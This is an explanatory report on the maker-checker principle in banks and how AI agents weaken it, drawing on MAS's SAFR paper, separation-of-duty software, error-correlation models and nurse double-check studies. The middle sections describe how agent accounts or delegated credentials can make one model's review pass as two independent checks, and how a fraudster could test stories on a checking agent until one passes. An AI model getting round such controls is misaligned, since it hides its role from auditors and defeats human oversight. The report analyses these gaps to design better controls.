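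The guidelines are firmer about responsibility. Institutions remain accountable for AI used in their services, even when someone else developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys an agent to review alert closures therefore cannot shift responsibility for them to the vendor. This requirement addresses the third purpose of the four-eyes principle, making someone responsible, and has little to do with the other two.

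On 3 July 2026, Singapore's MAS published a separate paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it developed with financial institutions and technology firms. Although it comes from a regulator, the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

SAFR proposes checkpoints between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that this is because agents increasingly act on their own, and faster than people can practically intervene. The checkpoint verifies that the proposed action stays within limits the institution has set in advance, and records it. Some actions trigger a human review. For example, a treasury agent might be allowed to move up to €50,000 between the bank's own accounts. The checkpoint would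 let it move €30,000 to one of those accounts, but would stop a €30,000 transfer to an unknown supplier or send it to a person.

Although this software checkpoint resembles the checker in maker-checker, it can usually establish only that an action is permitted, not that it is correct. If the agent misreads an invoice and pays €30,000 instead of €3,000, the checkpoint would allow the payment because both amounts are within the agent's authority. The checkpoint belongs with the "computer-programmed controls" that the OCC listed in 2001, alongside a second reviewer rather than in place of one.

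Fintech News Singapore reported that SAFR is aimed at agents that can act on their own, such as by initiating payments or approving credit applications, rather than those that only produce recommendations for human review. Many compliance agents therefore formally fall outside its focus, including those that draft the reasons for closing an alert. But if the analyst approves every draft within ten seconds, the agent is in effect closing the alerts itself. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), industry participants have tested the framework in areas including payments and compliance reviews.

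### How software enforces the rule

MaRisk requires banks that process loans electronically to secure the separation of functions through suitable procedures and safeguards. In practice, somebody has to translate "two areas" or "two persons" into something a program can test, such as user names, roles and records of past actions.

The bank first gives each user one or more roles, each of which carries permissions. For example, an analyst may submit the closure of an alert, and a senior reviewer may approve it. The strictest version of the maker-checker rule, known in access control as static separation of duty, forbids anyone to hold both roles. This is simple to audit because violations show up in a list of users and their roles, but it is awkward in a small team, where the senior reviewer may have to do an analyst's work when somebody is ill.

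Many systems therefore let a person hold both roles and forbid them to use both on the same item. When user *u* tries to approve item *t*, the software applies a test like this:

> *u* holds the checker's role, and *u* ≠ maker(*t*)

The usual rule bars people from approving their own submissions. This leaves a gap when more than two people handle an item. For example, Anna enters a payment of €25,000 to a supplier, and Ben returns it because the account number looks wrong. Clara corrects the number and resubmits the payment, so the software now lists her as the maker. Anna can then approve the payment, even though she chose the supplier and the amount.

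A history-based check closes this gap. The software keeps the set *H*(*t*) of everyone who has created or changed the item and lets *u* approve it only if *u* is not in the set. Anna is in the set, so she cannot approve. Ravi Sandhu described a scheme of this kind in *Transaction Control Expressions for Separation of Duties* (1988). Each document carries a list of the steps it must go through and the role that performs each, and the system records who did what. For example, a clerk prepares a cheque, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk must issue it.

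The designer must still decide how far back the history goes. If Anna adds a fictitious supplier to the bank's list of payees on Monday and approves Clara's payment to it on Thursday, she has had no part in creating the payment. To stop her, *H*(*t*) must include whoever changed the supplier's record. The designer faces the same question with agents, because an agent's work depends on instructions and data sources that somebody set up weeks earlier.

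### The Clark–Wilson model

The best-known general account of such controls is *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about errors and fraud, and that their bookkeeping had long relied on two ideas to prevent them. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means that staff may change records only in set ways that keep the books consistent, and the second is separation of duty.

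In their model, the data that matter are "constrained data items". A payment record is one. Nobody may edit it directly. Users can change it only through approved programs, which Clark and Wilson called transformation procedures, such as "enter payment" and "authorize payment". The system stores a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data:

- (Anna, enter payment, supplier payments)
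- (Ben, authorize payment, supplier payments)

If Anna tries to run "authorize payment", the system finds no matching entry and refuses. It must also authenticate each user and keep an unalterable log with enough detail to reconstruct what happened.

The computer enforces four of Clark and Wilson's nine rules, for example by refusing any combination that is not on the list. The other five require a responsible person to examine the system and certify it. Separation of duty involves both kinds of rule, because the computer enforces the list but a person has to certify that the list separates the duties. If the security officer gives Anna a second account called "anna2" with the right to authorize, the computer will still enforce the list, even though it no longer separates the duties.

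Two of Clark and Wilson's other rules bear directly on agents. One requires a procedure that accepts data from outside the controlled system, such as a clerk's typed entry, to either turn the data into a valid constrained item or reject them. A program can do this for an account number by testing the format and the check digits. An agent's summary of an alert is also unverified input when it enters the case file. A program can confirm that every field contains text, but it would have to compare the summary with the account records to confirm that it mentions all four branches where the café's owner deposited cash. To catch subtler omissions, it would also need a test for what a good investigator would have thought relevant.

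The other rule separates the people who certify a procedure from those who use it. Whoever can approve or alter the "authorize payment" program may not run it on live payments. For an agent, altering the program may mean editing a paragraph of instructions. A team leader who submits alert closures and can also edit the checking agent's instructions could add a sentence telling it to accept cash-intensive restaurants as low risk. The log would still show a separate maker and checker, because the agent has its own account. Under the Clark–Wilson rule, the team leader should lose either the power to submit closures or the power to edit the instructions.

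Clark and Wilson knew that separation of duty fails if employees collude. They suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that a dishonest employee cannot count on working with an accomplice. This works because people differ, and a randomly chosen colleague may refuse to collude. Random assignment among twenty copies of the same agent would achieve much less, since a file that deceives one copy will probably deceive the rest.

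### Two user names and one reviewer

All of these checks compare user names, so they are only as reliable as the link between a user name and whoever uses it. With human staff, that link fails mainly when people share passwords, but with agents it can fail even when everyone follows the bank's instructions.

Consider the café alert again. Anna, a first-level analyst, has an AI assistant that works inside her session and under her login. It reads the account, overlooks the deposit at the fourth branch and writes a convincing reason for closure. Anna submits it. Ben works in quality control, in a different department, and has the same assistant. He has told it to go through his queue and approve closures that are well supported by the file. It reads the summary, finds the reasoning sound and approves. The log reads:

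| Step | User | Role | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submit closure | anna | Analyst | Submitted |
| Approve closure | ben | Quality control | Approved |

Ben has a different role from the maker, does not appear in the item's history, and reports to a different manager. Yet the same model has read the file twice, the second time with its own earlier conclusion available to it, and perhaps neither person has looked at the account. An examiner who later reads the log will see an ordinary review by two people.

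Ben's assistant was acting under delegated credentials, meaning it used rights that belonged to him. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), by Michael Jones and colleagues, is a technical standard for doing this more transparently. It covers the tokens that programs present to prove what they may do, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the receiving system cannot tell the program from the person, whereas a delegation token names both, so the log could read "Ben, through assistant 14". A bank that insisted on delegation could at least count how many of Ben's approvals he made himself.

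When one agent passes a task to another, the token can list the whole chain of agents. But under the standard, the system that decides whether to allow the action should consider only the person and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. If assistant 14 prepared the closure and then had assistant 15 submit it, an ordinary access check would not take assistant 14 into account. A bank that wants a history-based rule for agents has to build it separately.

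The other obvious remedy is to give each agent its own account, which makes the record more accurate but does not make the reviewers more independent. A bank could register "alert-agent-maker" and "alert-agent-checker", give them different roles and run the same model with nearly the same instructions behind both. The self-approval test would still pass because the account names differ. If a bank first sets up a single agent account, the software will stop it from approving its own closures, and a project team with a deadline may add a second account to get around the block.

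Ownership of the agent causes a similar difficulty. If Anna configures the maker agent and then approves its output under her own name, the software records an agent and a person. This arrangement may be reasonable for catching errors, and many banks would regard it as standard, but it gives almost no protection against fraud because Anna controls both steps.

A bank could extend the history-based check to deal with these cases. For each item it would record the people who handled it or who control an agent that did, *P*(*t*), and the models that contributed, *M*(*t*). A proposed checker *u* would then have to pass a longer test:

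> no person behind *u* is in *P*(*t*), and, if *u* is an agent, its model is not in *M*(*t*)

In the café example, the test blocks Ben's assistant because the assistant's model wrote the closure. It allows Ben to approve the closure if he reviews the file himself. It also stops Anna from approving the output of an agent she configured.

Banks may not have the information the test requires. Two products from different vendors can run on the same underlying model, and a vendor may change the model without changing the product's name. In its comments on the FSB's draft, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warned of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central oversight and provenance becomes hard to establish. A bank that does not know which agents it has cannot keep *M*(*t*) up to date.

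The test also misses the simplest case, in which Anna and Ben each review the alert personally but both rely on the same agent's summary. Software can help a little by recording whether Ben opened the account's transactions before he approved. That would show that he had a chance to find the missing deposit, but not that he looked for it.

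## How much a second reviewer adds when errors are shared

When Anna and Ben both clear the café's alert after reading the same summary, the bank has paid for two reviews. How much the second review adds depends on how often Ben errs on the cases that Anna gets wrong.

As an invented example, suppose that 200 of the alerts a bank receives in a year concern customers who are laundering money, and that Anna and Ben each miss 10% of them. Working alone, Anna would clear 20 alerts that she should have escalated. Ben reviews everything she clears, and either of them can escalate, so a case is missed only if both miss it. If Ben's mistakes are independent of Anna's, he misses 10% of her 20, which leaves 2 missed cases. If he errs on exactly the same cases as Anna, all 20 remain missed.

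### From 2 missed cases to 20

A standard formula covers these two extremes and everything in between:

> joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of suspicious cases that Anna and Ben each miss, both 0.1. Their product is the joint miss rate expected by chance. The error correlation, *ρ* (rho), measures how much more often than chance the two reviewers fail on the same cases. The square root, 0.09 in this example, puts *ρ* on the scale of a miss rate.

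| *ρ* | Joint miss rate | Cases missed out of 200 | Ben's miss rate on the cases Anna missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 halves Ben's contribution, from 18 cases caught to 9. The correlation can reach 1 only if both reviewers miss equally often. It can also fall below zero, to about −0.11 here, if they never miss the same case.

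Nuclear engineers have used equivalent arithmetic for decades. THERP, a method for estimating operator error in power plants, defines five levels of dependence between one action and the next. At "high dependence", an action that normally fails with probability *k* fails with probability (1 + *k*)/2 once the previous action has failed. With *k* at 10%, this gives 55%, the same as *ρ* = 0.5. At THERP's "low" and "moderate" levels, about 3 and 5 cases would be missed, respectively.

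These levels have little evidence behind them, so they are a weak basis for estimating dependence between bank reviewers. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the 1983 handbook gave no documented basis for the values and recommended revising them, yet analysts still use them unchanged. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates from student operators on a reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, and each estimate rested on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. Each pair also consisted of successive actions by one operator, which is different from one person checking another. The table therefore uses 0.5 only as a round middle value.

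A bank can't calculate its own *ρ* from its ordinary records either, because nobody flagged the cases that both reviewers missed. The method biologists use to count fish in a lake can estimate the total number of suspicious cases, but it assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Anna and Ben review the same files separately, and the bank multiplies the numbers they each catch and divides by the number they both catch. If their errors are independent, they each catch 180 suspicious cases and have 162 in common, so the estimate is 180 × 180 / 162 = 200. Between them they found 198, so the bank correctly concludes that they missed 2.

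With *ρ* at 0.5, however, they find 189 cases between them, 171 of them found by both. The estimated total is about 189.5, so the bank concludes that it has missed less than one case when it has missed 11. The shortcut assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, so the more errors they share, the fewer missed cases it estimates. Planting test files with known answers is more work but avoids this problem.

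### Two people reading one summary

An agent's summary creates error correlation in a way that is easy to model. Suppose Anna and Ben read only the summary, and in a share *q* of the suspicious cases it omits the decisive fact, such as the cash deposit at the fourth branch. Neither of them can catch those cases. In the remaining cases the fact is there to see, and they overlook it independently, at rates *m*₁ and *m*₂. Then:

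> joint miss rate = *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*₁*m*₂

Let *q* be 5% and both reading error rates 10%. The summary hides the decisive fact in 10 of the 200 cases. Anna and Ben both overlook it in about 2 of the other 190, so about 12 cases get through, against 2 if both had read the full file independently. Adding more reviewers does not solve the problem:

| Number of reviewers | Cases missed if all read only the summary | Cases missed if all read the full file independently |
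| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29 | 20 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | Practically 0 |

The second reader of the summary is still worth having, since 17 of the 29 cases that the first would miss are reading errors that the second corrects. More readers could catch at most 2 of the remaining 12. Everyone would miss the other 10, because *q* does not depend on how many people read the summary.

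Dietrich and List (2004) give a more general version of this result for juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They start from Condorcet's theorem that a large enough jury voting by majority is almost certainly right if jurors err independently and each is right more often than not. They object that jurors in a real trial all see the same evidence, which may mislead them all. For example, the wind might blow an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime.

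In their model, jurors differ only in how they interpret this shared evidence. Dietrich and List call evidence misleading if even an ideal interpreter would draw the wrong conclusion from it. As the jury grows, its chance of reaching the correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The café summary without the fourth deposit could well be misleading in this sense. If so, Ben's decision to clear the alert would not show that he was careless.

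A bank can tell its reviewers to gather their own evidence, which courts generally forbid jurors to do. Suppose Ben opens the account records for every case and misses 10% of the suspicious ones, regardless of what the summary left out. The joint miss rate becomes *q**m*₂ + (1 − *q*)*m*₁*m*₂, and the number of missed cases falls from 12 to about 3. Only one of the two reviewers has to check the source to get most of the benefit.

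But Ben has to open the records even when the summary looks fine. If he opens them only when something seems odd, he will seldom do so for the 10 cases that matter, because an omission usually leaves nothing odd to notice. Opening a random half of the files would be better, though he would still miss about 7 cases.

A clear summary probably helps people notice what it does contain, which the model has so far left out. Suppose it cuts each reviewer's reading errors from 10% to 2%. One person reading the summary now misses about 14 cases, compared with 20 for one person reading the full file. Two people reading the summary miss about 10, compared with 2 for two people reading the full file. The agent therefore reduces the number of cases each reviewer misses alone but increases the number the pair misses, and a bank that tested it on one analyst at a time would see only the improvement.

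### Why separate reviewers fail on the same hard cases

All these comparisons use 2 missed cases as the benchmark for two people who read the full file. This is too generous to people, because some cases are harder than others for nearly everyone.

Software engineers had proposed that, for critical systems such as flight controls, separate teams write several versions of the same program, hoping that a mistake in one version would not recur in the others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why separating the teams is not enough to prevent shared mistakes. For each input *x*, they considered the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on *x*. Later authors called this share the difficulty of *x*, written *θ*(*x*). For alerts, it would be the share of qualified reviewers who would miss case *x*.

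Two reviewers picked separately both miss a given case with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all cases, this gives:

> joint miss rate = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the probability that both reviewers fail if their errors are independent. The variance is positive unless every case is equally hard, so even reviewers who have never met and don't see each other's notes will fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

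Suppose that 180 of the 200 suspicious alerts are fairly obvious, and reviewers miss 5% of them. The other 20 are hard, perhaps because the customer has a convincing business story, and reviewers miss 55%. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but a pair now misses 6.5 cases on average, 6 of them hard. The correlation is 0.25, although neither reviewer has influenced the other. The 12 cases missed by the summary readers look less bad compared with 6.5, but are still nearly twice as many.

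Assuming independence is more dangerous when errors are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a contrived example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.003% of demands, but in the example they do so on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often.

Experiments support the basic point. In a 1986 experiment described by Littlewood and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found 429 joint failures among programs written by AI agents, where independence predicted 115.

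Redundancy still helped in the Knight and Leveson results. Groups of three versions that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as a single version. But some single versions were more reliable than some groups of three, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures coincide, and the two alert examples suggest they were right. The correlations are similar, about 0.31 for the pair reading the same summary and 0.25 for the pair facing hard cases. But a third reviewer would nearly halve the misses in the hard-case example, from 6.5 to about 3.4, while the summary readers would still miss at least 10.

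This assumes that any one reviewer can escalate. A large panel deciding by majority would catch nearly all the plain cases but few of the hard ones, because 55% of its members would vote to clear each hard case. It would miss about 20 cases, no better than a single reviewer.

### When different kinds of reviewers help

A bank can try to choose a checker who finds different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

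> joint miss rate = (average of *θ*ᴬ × average of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ

The covariance is large if both kinds of reviewers struggle with the same cases and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. In the example, let each kind of reviewer have 20 hard cases, with the same miss rates of 5% and 55% as before:

| Hard cases the two kinds of reviewers share | Cases both miss |
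| --- | --- |
| All 20 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 4 |
| None | 1.5 |

When the reviewers share no hard cases, the pair misses fewer than the 2 cases expected under independence. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in another, rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Diversity can help even without a negative correlation, as in the middle row, which is already a good improvement on the first.

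A checker can also be too inaccurate for its diversity to be useful. Suppose a bank replaces Ben with a checker that misses 40% of all suspicious cases, plain and hard alike. This checker's errors are uncorrelated with Anna's, but the two together miss 8 cases, more than the 6.5 that Anna and Ben miss. The replacement would improve on Ben only if it missed less than about a third of cases.

In these terms, buying the checking agent from a second vendor adds diversity only if it changes which cases are hard. Having one reviewer start from the transactions and another from the ownership records might add more, though this is a guess. Engineers have studied the question for much longer in software, but Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does "diversity" in development reduce common failures?*, still regarded it as open which development practices work best. Littlewood and colleagues concluded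 that designers have to measure how far failures coincide rather than assume that separate development makes them independent.

### Two approvals to clear, or two to escalate

In all these examples, a single reviewer could escalate a case. Many compliance departments also have a step that has the opposite effect, where a second person must agree before a case goes further.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways for organisations to accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from both reviewers. In a polyarchy, it needs only one approval, so a project that the first reviewer rejects goes to the second. If each reviewer accepts a given project with probability *p*, and their judgments are independent, the project passes with probability *p*² in a hierarchy and *p*(2 − *p*) in a polyarchy. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad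 projects but also fewer good ones.

To apply this to alerts, add 10,000 innocent alerts to the 200 suspicious ones, and suppose that each reviewer wrongly escalates 5% of them.

| Rule | Misses, *ρ* = 0 | False alarms, *ρ* = 0 | Misses, *ρ* = 0.5 | False alarms, *ρ* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 500 | 20 | 500 |
| Both must agree to clear | 2 | 975 | 11 | 738 |
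| Both must agree to escalate | 38 | 25 | 29 | 262 |

Requiring two people to clear an alert cuts misses by 90% but nearly doubles false alarms. Requiring two people to escalate an alert almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles misses. Both effects are weaker when the reviewers' errors are correlated, because the second reviewer is then more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

"Two people must approve" is therefore ambiguous for an alert, whereas approving a payment can only mean releasing the money. Sah and Stiglitz similarly point out that letting either reviewer accept is equivalent to requiring both to veto in order to reject. The wording of the rule matters less than which outcome needs both reviewers.

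When a second-level reviewer sees only the alerts that the first analyst escalated, the bank in effect files a report only if both people agree. In the example, adding this reviewer raises misses from 20 to 38, because the reviewer wrongly drops 18 cases that the analyst had escalated. A reviewer who investigates more thoroughly would probably drop fewer, but could not bring the total below 20 without also reviewing the alerts the analyst closed.

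The two rules differ only on alerts where the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on those alerts. If their errors were independent, Anna and Ben would disagree on 36 suspicious alerts and 950 innocent ones. Escalating all of these makes sense if a miss harms the bank and the public more than about 26 times as much as a false alarm does. This seems plausible when a false alarm takes an hour of an investigator's time, and less so when it means an innocent customer loses an account.

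### Independent errors and independent interests

When auditors and supervisors call a reviewer independent, they usually mean that the reviewer does not gain from the maker's decision, answer to the maker or owe the maker a favour. This could be called independence of interest. It differs from the statistical independence in the formulas (a low *ρ*), and a reviewer can easily have one without the other.

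The two people voting on the German bakery's loan had independent interests, but their errors were highly correlated because they both relied on accounts that omitted a tax debt. Two sisters, one trained as an accountant and the other as a police officer, might make very different mistakes, but a bank still should not let one approve the other's payments, because their interests are not independent.

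Statistical independence helps the four-eyes principle serve its first purpose, catching honest errors, while independence of interest mainly helps with its second, stopping insider fraud. Assigning responsibility requires neither kind of independence in the strict sense, although a person who answers for a decision must have been free to refuse it.

The formulas for honest errors can be badly wrong about fraud, because they assume that cases arrive without regard to who will review them, whereas a dishonest maker chooses what to submit. If Anna knows which stories reviewers find convincing, she will use one of them, so her scheme will resemble the hard cases that reviewers miss 55% of the time. Two honest reviewers with no connection to her would then both miss it about 30% of the time, although on average they both miss only about 3% of cases.

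She may also be able to choose the checker. Suppose 2% of employees would knowingly approve a fraudulent payment. If the bank assigns the checker at random, Anna has a 2% chance of getting one of them. If she can approach any of 30 colleagues, the chance that at least one is willing is about 45%. But she would take a risk with each person she asked, and that risk is a large part of why the control works.

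She might not run that risk with a checking agent. If she has access to another copy of the agent, she can try different versions of her story on it until one passes. She has then found a checker that will approve her scheme, even though the agent has no stake in it and may seem independent of her.

### Checkers who count on another check

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer's miss rate stays the same whoever else is reviewing, but real people may adjust. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, even conscientious reviewers who want the best overall result would do so. When a project needs two approvals, each reviewer should apply a looser standard than a reviewer whose approval is final, because someone else will look at whatever gets through. This is reasonable if both reviewers understand the system, but it means that the *p* in *p*² changes when the bank adds a second reviewer.

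They deliberately left out incentives, which can make matters worse. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models a team whose members each look for errors and all suffer the same punishment if an error gets through. Looking carefully takes effort, and a member gains less from that effort when a colleague is more likely to catch the error, so each person's miss rate rises as the team grows. Whether the team as a whole becomes more reliable depends on how much effort people save by being a little less careful.

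In one example that fits Cheng's assumptions, the second reviewer adds nothing. Suppose halving a reviewer's miss rate takes the same extra effort whatever the starting rate. If a single reviewer would accept a 10% miss rate, two reviewers who behave alike will each let theirs rise to about 32%. If their errors are independent, their joint miss rate is again 10%, and the bank still misses 20 of the 200 cases.

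Correlated errors leave less room for reviewers to become less careful. If *ρ* is 0.5, the pair does no better than one careful person once each reviewer's error rate rises from 10% to about 17%.

A person paired with an agent may save effort in this way, though the agent does not. Under the same assumptions, a reviewer who knows that the agent misses only 10% of cases already has the protection they would have chosen working alone, so they have no reason to check the cases at all. This is an extreme result from a simple model, but it is worrying that a better agent gives the person less reason to be careful.

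The same concern arose over the number of guards at American nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could produce less security. He worried that guards might shirk, that a single cause might defeat several of them at once, and that people might overcompensate, taking greater risks because they feel protected. In a bank, overcompensation could mean that sales staff accept riskier customers because compliance will check them.

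Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with increasing numbers of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A published reply, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, agreed that such effects deserve careful thought but noted that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

The models can't show how much people slacken. In Cheng's model, reviewers know how often their colleagues err and care only about punishment and effort. Actual reviewers rarely know their own miss rate or anyone else's, and some would be ashamed to sign a file they hadn't read.

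## Experiments and field studies with two human reviewers

Hospitals have measured what a second reviewer adds more closely than banks have. In many children's hospitals two nurses must check a medicine before a child receives it, and researchers can afterwards compare the dose with the prescription. Banks often can't find out whether a customer they cleared was laundering money, which is probably why no comparable study of alerts seems to exist. In the hospital results, human checkers achieve a good deal less than two independent reviewers would, so a bank deciding whether an agent is good enough to be the checker should compare it with actual human checkers, not with that ideal.

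### Two nurses and one dose

In one of the most detailed studies, at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded the drug, the amount, how the nurse gave it and the kind of check, but did not see the patients' charts. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the charts. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except wrong timing. The study therefore measured the errors that remained after the check.

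Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. It also said in some detail that the check had to be independent, and that nurses must not tell each other about the medicine before or during it. The observers saw something else:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the margin of uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study found no benefit from double checks, but a useful benefit remains possible. The checking nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, and the researchers estimated that this time cost the whole hospital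 about A$2.7 million a year.

For another 1,577 doses, a double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Nearly all of these checks were primed as well, so priming can't be the only reason the compulsory checks achieved so little. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check. A nurse who asks because of a doubt can tell the colleague where to look, and the colleague knows the request isn't routine. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

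Quality control of alerts resembles the compulsory checks. The reviewer reads the analyst's reasons before forming a view, and does this for every file in the queue, whether or not the analyst had doubts. But the nurses could compare the dose with a chart, so their task was closer to checking a payment than to deciding whether a café owner's story about a van is plausible. The result therefore gives reason for concern about alert reviews, but it can't be used to estimate how well they work.

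### The case for double-checking

The Sydney result is less of an outlier than it may seem. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies from a search up to October 2018, only three of them of good quality. One of the three, from a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to 56% lower odds of an error. The second found no significant difference, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that double-checking doesn't work.

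Many of the other studies had trouble counting errors. A trial on Australian geriatric wards, published in 1992, covered about 129,000 doses and found 2.1 errors per 1,000 with two nurses and 3.0 with one. The observers in Sydney found roughly 700 per 1,000. The patients and drugs were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the method, because the 1992 trial relied on charts and incident reports, which miss errors that staff don't notice. A bank that calculates its error rate from staff logs will miss those errors too.

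Defenders of double-checking reasonably object to the weak results on the grounds that hospitals have hardly tried independent checks, the form defenders recommend. The Sydney study had only 36 independent checks, far too few to evaluate. NursingCenter's *Lit Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) notes that only two of the 13 studies described the checks as independent and also looked at errors, and that both favoured double-checking.

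One of those two appears to be a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a mock patient and the researchers planted two errors. Among pairs who had to double-check, 33% noticed the wrong dose and all noticed the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of the others. Koyama and colleagues report that nurses in this trial found both errors more often in independent checks than in primed ones. But with so few pairs, the difference for the wrong dose could have been chance, and the two groups were handling different drugs, one of which nurses may treat with more caution. The trial can accurately be described either as support for double-checking, as NursingCenter does, or as showing no significant association, as Koyama and colleagues do.

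If independent checks work but a clear written policy produces them 1% of the time, a bank can't expect much from a written procedure telling reviewers to form their own view first. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten the check, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and the feeling that the risk is low. Most of these have a counterpart in a compliance department at the end of the month. The blank re-key field on a payment screen may achieve more than a policy because it doesn't depend on the checker's good intentions.

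### What nurses found when the checks were independent

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a trial published in March, finally tested independent checks on a reasonable scale. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations, two per simulation. They prepared sets of medicines with planted errors, with either one nurse checking or both checking separately, in random order. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they knew how many the nurses missed, which the bank in the earlier examples could not know.

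The last column below, calculated from the single-check results, gives the share of errors two nurses would find if their mistakes were independent and each stayed as careful as when working alone.

| Nurses | One nurse checks | Two check separately | Two would find if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
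| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

For all nurses together, a second check reduced the share of missed errors from about 34% to 22%, which is about half the reduction that independent checks would have given. In the joint miss formula, this corresponds to a *ρ* of roughly 0.5, assuming nobody became less careful. Some nurses did, so the error correlation was probably lower.

An agent that finds a third of the errors a person has missed would match the average second nurse, at least in this simulation. That is a more realistic benchmark for a checking agent than the ideal in the last column. Double-checking took the nurses about five extra minutes per set of medicines.

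The average combines very different results for the two groups. Experienced nurses came close to the ideal when they worked in pairs. Early-career nurses did no better in pairs than alone and possibly did worse, though the six-point drop is within the margin of error. Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because alone they were at least as good as their experienced colleagues. They seem to have worked differently when someone else was also checking. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

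Compliance departments often give first-level alerts to their least experienced staff and have someone senior review the result. If junior analysts react as these nurses did, telling them that a second review will follow makes the first one less effective. The trial doesn't show whether they would, because it used planted errors with definite answers and the nurses knew they were in a simulation.

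Another simulation shows two ways a check can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* followed teams treating a mock emergency. When the nurses came to the double check, 29 errors remained, and they found none of them. In 14 cases, they checked the step that contained the error but didn't notice it. In the other 15, they apparently never checked that step. Software can help with skipped steps, for example by refusing an approval until the reviewer has opened the account's transactions, but it can do little for a reviewer who looks at the fourth cash deposit and sees nothing odd.

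### Two people watching one machine

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put in less effort because they are working in a group. Cheng's model predicted a similar effect, but not its strength in practice.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) used a task that resembles reviewing an agent's output. Participants had several jobs to do at once, one of which was to cross-check an automated process and catch its failures. Some monitored alone and others with a partner. Among those with a partner, some expected an evaluation of the team only, and the rest expected feedback on their own performance. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey took a similar approach in *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, where they used a mock chemical-plant control room and told some participants that a crewmate was monitoring the same process.

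People who expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone. In a hypothetical case where someone working alone finds 80% of failures, each partner would find 60%, and together they would find 84% if their misses were independent. An error correlation of about 0.17 between the partners would reduce that to 80%.

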